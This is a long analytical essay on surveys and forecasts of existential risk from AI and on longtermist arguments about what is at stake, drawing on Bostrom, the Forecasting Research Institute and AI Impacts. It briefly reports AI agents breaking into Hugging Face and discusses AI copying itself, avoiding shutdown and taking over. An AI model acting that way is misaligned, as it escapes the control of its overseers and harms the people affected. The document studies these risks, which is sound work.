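In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on a survey that he and Vincent Müller had run in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), posted online years later, reports the answers of 170 people from four groups, two of which were audiences at conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Respondents thought the outcome had about a one in three chance of being bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom warned readers not to make too much of these figures, and thought the medians gave too little weight to late dates.

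The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

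AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from 10 per cent and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites what appears to be the same survey, gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1 and 25 per cent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

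Ninety per cent of those invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusual. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may also attract people optimistic about the field's progress. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may also spend little time thinking about it. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

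Selection has a much stronger effect on smaller groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5 per cent.

The same caution applies to insiders who volunteer estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from recent months. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but nobody has collected estimates from colleagues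 who saw no reason to speak.

### How far wording moves the answers

AI Impacts asks some respondents to estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others to estimate when it will be possible to automate every occupation. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. It was 56 years later, compared with 69 years in the 2023 survey.

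AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The people asked about occupations first considered several particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem further away. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two forms of each question, one asking for the year by which an event reaches a given probability and the other asking for its probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, so the published median depends partly on the analyst's choices.

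Definitions of AGI differ just as much. The outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent of respondents said it already existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, sets a much higher bar. To meet it, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The institute puts its questions to a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg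 and colleagues, 2025) reports on the early rounds, with 339 experts.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 80 per cent, and gave 2050 as the median year if it happened. Superforecasters gave the same probability and 2047. Because these years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, though multiplying medians is only a rough guide. On the same assumption, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive before 2039, or about 20 per cent overall.

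Even a professional forecasting team can misreport its own survey results. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question that asked forecasters what percentage of panellists in 2030 would call progress rapid. The institute had presented the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. But a forecaster certain of rapid progress might still expect half the panel to call it something else, and so answer 50%.

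Estimates of risk also depend on how "catastrophe" is defined. In a University of Queensland (2026) report, experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A bad enough series of cyberattacks could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these figures are weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

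### Forecasters who argued for months

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament to find out whether people would agree more after hearing each other's reasons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

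One question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked its panel about the same kind of event in May and June 2026. The later medians are reported by Insider.gr, a Greek news site summarizing a Bloomberg article.

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
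| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, but their estimate for 2100 barely moved. The experts' figures may be lower only because different experts were chosen. Panellists thought the speed of AI progress mattered a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives 2 per cent by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The institute stopped collecting answers on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the table doesn't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind.

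*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project in April and May 2023 that tried harder to find the source of the disagreement. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants. For eight weeks the groups read, exchanged arguments and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

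The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. Sceptics gave this a 90 per cent chance, and concerned participants 88 per cent. Dividing each group's final estimate by these figures implies that such AI has about a 23 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2100 according to the concerned group, and about 0.13 per cent according to the sceptics. The groups disagreed about whether systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well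 society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and lethal technology, while the concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research was going, so news that reassured one group might not change the other's view. Another informative crux was whether a participant's peers would change their minds.

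Some of the disagreement came from general habits of thought. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both are crude analogies, and neither shows how often more capable machines would destroy their makers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range questions that had been resolved by the middle of 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a 21.4 per cent probability to the result that language models achieved on a mathematics test, while superforecasters had given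 it 9.3 per cent. The probabilities were 25 and 7.2 per cent for the result on a general knowledge test, and 43.5 and 20.1 per cent for the result on a reading test.

The experts gave each of the three actual results between 2 and 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this wrongly treats the results as independent, when the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. The results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of progress. They are much weaker evidence about whether powerful systems would have dangerous goals, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

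### What has happened since

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. That is eight doublings in roughly three years, or one every four and a half months.

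The panel was too cautious about this as well. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability would reach 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated Mythos's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will pass eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.

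Scores on fixed tests have risen even more abruptly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, after its makers had corrected the set. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer measure how much later models improve.

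An agent that succeeds half the time on sixteen-hour tasks is still far from a dependable worker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Toby Ord's finding that METR's data fit a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under this assumption, the horizon at 99 per cent reliability is about one-seventieth of the horizon at 50 per cent. A 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would therefore be about 14 minutes at 99 per cent, and perhaps less, since METR's two figures for Mythos are further apart than the model predicts. METR's tasks are also mostly software and research engineering, where a program can often check whether the agent has succeeded.

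The strongest case against a short timeline is that nobody has yet shown that AI can speed up its own development in a lasting way. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Before the test, seven of twelve coauthors had predicted that a failure would come from a lack of creativity and judgement. Two papers are a small sample, but the test involved the kind of open-ended work that an intelligence explosion needs. *Will AI kill us all* similarly argues that programs that rewrite their own code do not by themselves demonstrate self-sustaining growth in general intelligence.

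Horizons have been doubling faster since 2024, but companies have also spent far more on computers and staff, so AI improving AI may not be the cause. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might come. The measurements support shorter timelines than most forecasters gave, but they don't settle whether progress will speed up further.

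### What an outsider can defend

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in October 2026, objects to using any of these probabilities. Its writers support forecasting in general, and one advises the institute's panel. They argue that no validated method exists for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, and that putting a number on a vague fear makes it look like a measurement. They think governments owe people a better justification for restricting their freedom.

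Critics are right that these probability estimates have no track record. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that forecasters are usually tested by setting a deadline and waiting, which is little use when the prediction is that everyone will die. But a donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety isn't coercing anyone, and she has to choose even if she doesn't name a probability. Choosing malaria nets also depends on a view of the odds. It is better to state that view as a range and admit how much of it is guesswork.

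Language models now make forecasts too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He lists conditional questions, the kind needed for a chain of steps, among the remaining challenges. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), also from November, reports 241 models' answers to the AI Impacts question. The models were probably trained on text about the survey, so their agreement with the median researcher adds little evidence. Harford reports that the institute's own AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent.

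An outsider who cannot tell which human group is right can give each some weight. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in twenty that the concerned group's 20 per cent is the better estimate, and otherwise accepts the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. Her credence in existential catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%.

She can get below 1 per cent only if she is more than 95 per cent sure that the sceptics are right. Weighting the two groups equally gives about 10 per cent. A group chosen for its concern does deserve less weight, because otherwise any group of alarmed people could raise the answer. But AI Impacts did not choose its researchers for their concern, and half of them gave at least 10 per cent. A credence above 20 per cent would exceed even the concerned group's median. A range of about 1 to 20 per cent is therefore defensible. If she needs a single figure, she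 could use 5 per cent, which gives the concerned group a quarter of the weight.

She could defend a 20 to 60 per cent chance of AGI, in the institute's strict sense, by 2040 and a 40 to 80 per cent chance by 2050. The lower figures come from the panel, and the higher ones allow for how often forecasters have underestimated progress.

These estimates of catastrophe already account for the precautions forecasters expect. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters are surely counting on governments to restrict the technology. The risk would be higher without effective precautions, so a low estimate doesn't by itself show that they are unnecessary.

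## How much is at stake, with and without future generations

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, about 8 billion people would die. Bostrom thinks these deaths would be only a small part of the loss, because the dead could have had an enormous number of descendants. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought that killing the last 1 per cent would be far worse, because the survivors could have rebuilt a civilisation that might last another billion years.

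### How many people there could be

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom first estimates how many people could live if humanity never left Earth. If the planet stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it can sustain 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The population assumption is cautious, since a billion is only an eighth of the present population, but assuming a billion habitable years is bold.

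His larger estimates add space travel, and then computers that run minds. For the figure of 10⁵⁸ lives in *Superintelligence*, he assumes that automated spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach about 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range. Solar collectors around each star would power computers performing 10⁴⁷ operations a second, and a typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds. The total is

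10²⁰ × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁸⁵ operations.

Simulating a whole human brain might take 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred years is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so a simulated life of that length would take roughly 10²⁷ operations. Dividing 10⁸⁵ operations by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives. The same conversion appears in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Lives of 100 years |
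|---|---|---|
| Earth only (2013) | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Other planets (2013) | One star in 1,000 has a planet that can support as many people as that | 10³² |
| Other planets (2014) | One star in ten has such a planet, and ships reach more stars | 10³⁵ |
| Digital minds (2013) | Each star powers 10⁴² operations a second | 10⁵² |
| Digital minds (2014) | Each star powers 10⁴⁷ operations a second | 10⁵⁸ |

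These numbers measure how many lives there is room for, whether or not anyone ever creates them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) repeats the figures of 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸, assuming that the observable universe contains no other intelligent civilisation. The digital estimates also assume that a program that copies a brain would be conscious. To calculate the expected number of lives, one has to assign a probability to each scenario. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, found no serious earlier attempt to do so.

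### One millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom uses the smallest estimate to show how little a person would have to achieve. One millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

A cut in risk too small for anyone to detect would therefore be worth as much, in expectation, as saving 100 million people. He then gives the estimate of 10⁵² digital lives a 1 per cent chance of being right and supposes that the risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this at 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰, so his result is ten billion times too small. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far more lives than an altruist could save in any other way.

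From these calculations he derives a rule he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepts that there are other moral aims. Maximin, by contrast, is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since some cosmic accident could kill everyone whatever people did, a follower of maximin would have to act as if extinction were coming, and might as well enjoy the time left.

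An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bostrom's definition also covers permanent stagnation and futures in which advanced technology produces little of value, for instance because unconscious machines have replaced people. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it is biologically human. If an AI takeover killed everyone, billions of people would die, but the long-run value he is counting would be lost only if the machines' own future were worth little. Much of that value might survive if the machines led rich and happy lives.

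### Whether possible people count

Bostrom assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when somebody lives it, or on whether that person would have existed anyway. Many people instead hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, a couple who decide against having children do not wrong the children they would have had, and human extinction would not be worse for people who would never be born.

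The simplest version of this view conflicts with common judgments about ordinary policies. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste cheaply, and the waste poisons a region 300 years later. The decision also affects who takes which job and who meets whom, so none of the people living there by then would have existed under a safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has made none of them worse off. Most people nevertheless think the government did something wrong. But if possible people count in full, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy, which is also hard to accept.

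One compromise is to count possible people for less than actual ones, but this makes little difference to Bostrom's calculation. If a possible life counts for one millionth of an actual one, 10¹⁶ future lives still count for as much as 10 billion present ones, more than the number of people now alive. The discount affects the decision only if the future is likely to hold far fewer people than he supposes.

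### Dangers in later centuries

Estimates of the value of reducing existential risk may well be too high. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad looks for ways writers have inflated that value. One of his objections is that humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next. Reaching the full 10¹⁶ lives would require surviving ten million centuries in a row.

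Suppose each later century carries the same risk r. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last about 1/r centuries in all. With a billion lives in each, reducing this century's risk by an amount δ gains

δ × 10⁹ ÷ r lives.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
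| 1 in a million | 10¹⁵ | 10 million lives |
| 1 per cent | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 10 per cent | 10¹⁰ | 100 lives |

At 10 per cent, the gain is close to the 80 lives that the same cut would be expected to save among the 8 billion people now alive. The longtermist's calculation then gives roughly the same answer as one that ignores the far future. Pessimism about the long run therefore weakens the case for action now, although campaigners often present the two together. If every century were equally dangerous, even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of lives.

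Bostrom answers that the danger should fall once humanity has mastered its technology. If people had settled many planets, a disaster on one could not kill everyone. Fewer dangerous inventions would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee the rest. If he is right, safe superintelligence is worth more than protection from a single hazard such as an asteroid, because it could also reduce later risks.

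But the risk has to fall a very long way. A drop from 10 per cent a century to 1 per cent only multiplies the gain by ten. For an even chance of surviving ten million centuries, the average risk must be about one in 14 million per century, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it will fall so low. Bostrom's defenders can reply that even a 1 per cent chance that the danger almost disappears leaves the expected number of future lives at about 10¹⁴. The tiny cut in risk is then worth a million lives, though nearly all of that value comes from a scenario that probably won't happen.

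### Small chances of vast value

A similar difficulty arises in an old puzzle, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at £2 and doubles with every tail. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay even £1,000 to play. Somebody who always maximises expected value will give up a certain and very large good for a minute chance of a big enough one, which philosophers call fanaticism.

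The objection sometimes confuses the chance of catastrophe, which at 1 to 20 per cent is not minute, with the much smaller chance that one person's help makes the difference. People sensibly act on small chances of that second sort. A voter in a large country may have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and voting can still be worthwhile if the result matters to millions. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is not far from that, but his 10⁻²⁰ is so small that nobody could tell whether a donation had lowered the risk by that much or raised it.

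It is hard to say when to stop trading probability for higher stakes, a problem Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explore in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). To illustrate, suppose a woman holds a ticket that is certain to save one life. She can swap it for one with 99 per cent of the chance of success that would save ten times as many lives, and she can repeat this trade as often as she likes. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 5,000 swaps, her chance of saving anyone is less than one in 10²¹. She must accept that this is the best ticket so far, refuse some swap that looked good, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

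She could also put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, shows the appeal of a ceiling with an example in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and peace and are wonderfully happy. Swapping this for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction would seem mad. With a ceiling, however, the value of helping someone today depends on how much good the universe already contains, including the lives of ancient peoples and any aliens. If it contains a great deal, human actions move the total along only a very short stretch of the curve that relates total good to value. That stretch is almost straight, so in practice she may act much like someone who doesn't accept a ceiling.

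Although no available rule is comfortable, it is reasonable to distrust a calculation whose answer depends almost entirely on one speculative scenario. But that is no reason to ignore a danger with a probability of several per cent.

### Futures between the best and the worst

Forethought mainly argues against maxipok itself. In one example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also be more authoritarian and make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. If a surviving world without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, yet anyone following maxipok would set it up.

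*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for doing nothing useful. The gain from the action is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

For the world government this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Maxipok is a good guide only when the second part is small, for example if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom himself has written that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad.

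There are some reasons to expect such a division. One is that any decent civilisation might gradually work out what is right and act on it. But a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Another is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than the usual ones, so that only futures devoted to it would have much value. Even then, groups with different values could share out the stars, and the value of the future would depend on how many stars went to the group with the better values.

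Actions taken now can have long-term effects only if later events don't wipe out their influence. In its paper, Forethought argues that advanced AI could make arrangements permanent. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and compare later versions with the original to check that their aims hadn't changed. Forethought considers some such lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Its suggestions include spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies, and carefully settling the legal rights of digital minds.

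This is a good argument against treating existential risk as the only thing that matters in the long run. It is a much weaker argument for giving superintelligence lower priority, because superintelligence is the main thing expected to lock the future in. The argument is also hard to act on because it requires predicting long-term effects. Most people can see that preventing everyone's death is an improvement, but it is far harder to know whether a clause in a treaty will make the next million years better or worse.

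### What people now alive stand to lose

The stakes are large even for someone who gives future generations no weight. A 5 per cent credence in a catastrophe that kills everyone implies 400 million expected deaths, and the range of 1 to 20 per cent implies 80 million to 1.6 billion. These figures somewhat overstate the expected deaths among people alive today, because some of them will die of other causes before 2100 and an existential catastrophe might leave survivors.

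Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a case based on present lives in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that governments would spend much more on preventing catastrophes if they applied the cost-benefit analysis they already use elsewhere. That analysis uses what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

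To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a catastrophe could kill all 330 million people in a country, and a programme lowers the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme saves 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, it is worth $3.3 trillion to the country's own citizens, and it would still be worth $33 billion if it were only a hundredth as effective. This calculation leaves out future generations and foreigners. Voters who have never heard of longtermism could accept it, which Shulman and Thornley regard as a large advantage in a democracy.

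A cause can pass a government's test without being the best one for a donor. A finance ministry that pays up to $10 million to save a life will approve many projects that an altruist should turn down, because charities can save lives for far less.

People also value things other than lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks that people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope of a more just society. On this view, the end of that project would be a loss regardless of how many descendants there would have been.

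### The cost of waiting

People now alive also stand to gain from superintelligence, but only if it arrives in their lifetimes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when they should want it, leaving aside future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

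His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has another 40 years to live. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

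which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends on how much people want very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If a person thought that 1,400 years was only twice as good as 40, it would be 50 per cent. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models allow for such caution. The simple model also leaves out who gets the extra years. Killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement in it, because the total number of years rises slightly, though most people would call that an atrocity.

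The choice is usually about when to launch superintelligence. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting makes sense as long as the improvement outweighs the deaths in the meantime. On Bostrom's assumptions, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that would take about nine years. A moderate preference for benefits that come sooner usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of benefits centuries away. Old and ill people have reason to want an earlier launch than young people do.

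The model exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of delay. Bostrom converts the 40 years into a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. At the real death rate of about 0.8 per cent, the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from 19 per cent to roughly 7 per cent, although the death rate would rise as today's population grew older.

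Bostrom's more detailed models often favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the actual system to study. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may refuse a later one that matters more, and that a ban may drive the work underground or into the military. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

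*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not withdraw Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reducing existential risk is the principal moral priority from an impersonal point of view. In the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse that point of view as well but left it out for length. On that view, if the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of it, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. For people now alive, each year of waiting has to lower the risk by something like one or two percentage points to be worth it.

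Neither answer makes safety research less important. If research made a safe launch possible a year earlier, it could save tens of millions of people now alive, which gives them an extra reason to support it. The harm from delay counts against stopping AI, and against long pauses in which nobody learns anything.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some altruists care most about preventing severe suffering and think that happiness elsewhere cannot easily make up for it. On a strong version of this view, an empty universe is no tragedy, although the way it became empty might be. These altruists fear a future with enormous numbers of beings in misery. Digital minds make such numbers possible. Bostrom and colleagues point out that countries in fierce economic competition might drop their protections for artificial workers, because any country that kept these protections would fall behind.

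The expected value of humanity's survival can be positive or negative depending on one's moral view. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an equally large future full of suffering. If the bad future counts as −100, survival has an expected value of 80. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight would count that future as −1,000, which lowers the expected value to −10. That person should still care a great deal about superintelligence, but would rather work on making it less likely to create suffering than on ensuring that humanity survives.

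*Beyond Existential Risk* presents an extreme case as a problem for anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good the world can be but not to how bad it can be. If one very happy solar system is already near the limit, then a civilisation that devoted all 10²² star systems in reach to misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy one is good. A chance of just over one in 10²² of that outcome would make human survival bad in expectation. Readers who reject arguments based on tiny chances of vast happiness should reject this one too. But the worry is much more serious if the chance of vast misery is not tiny, and working only to prevent extinction does nothing to address it.

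### Which moral views keep the premise

The premise that the loss would be exceptionally large holds on nearly every view that counts the deaths of people now alive as bad. It is strongest for longtermists who expect the danger to fall after this century. For longtermists who expect the danger to stay high, the loss is closer in scale to the deaths of everyone now alive. The same is true for people with person-affecting views, although they have to weigh the deaths that delay would cause against the lives that caution would save. Suffering-focused altruists also think a great deal is at stake, but they consider a cruel future the worst outcome, and some would not count a painless extinction as a loss at all.

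Rejecting the premise entirely requires one of two views, and few people hold either. The first is that the unborn don't count and that death does no harm to the person who dies. The second is that the machines' future would be good enough to make up for 8 billion deaths.

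## Whether extra money and work would change the outcome

A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people now alive would be an enormous loss, but no donor can pay to eliminate the whole risk. She can only fund a little more of the work that other people are already doing. Funding work on even a very large problem may be a poor use of her money if somebody else would have paid for the same work a month later.

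In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests how to choose what to work on before an intelligence explosion. The problem should be urgent, meaning the solution is needed before the explosion. Solving it should be robustly positive, meaning it would help in a wide range of circumstances. The problem should also respond to extra effort, so that one more researcher or grant makes a real difference. He thinks making people kinder would be urgent and good but probably wouldn't respond much to effort, because nobody has a good idea of how to do it. He has more hope for research on strategy and for building a capable group of researchers and donors who take the subject seriously.

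Bostrom calls this outlook "philosophy with a deadline". He argues that a discovery is valuable to the extent that people get it sooner than they otherwise would have. A mathematician who proves a theorem ten years before somebody else would have gives the world ten years' use of it. If superintelligent successors could settle old philosophical questions quickly, philosophers could leave those questions to them and work on making sure that there are competent successors. Slow projects may also miss the deadline. A student who starts seven years of training in 2026 will finish too late if AGI arrives in 2030, but in good time if it arrives in 2045.

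### The price of an expected life

Suppose a donor counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive. If $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves an expected 8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives. Counting future generations as well would make the cost per life saved far lower.

| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
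| 0.01 percentage points | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,200 | $122,000 |

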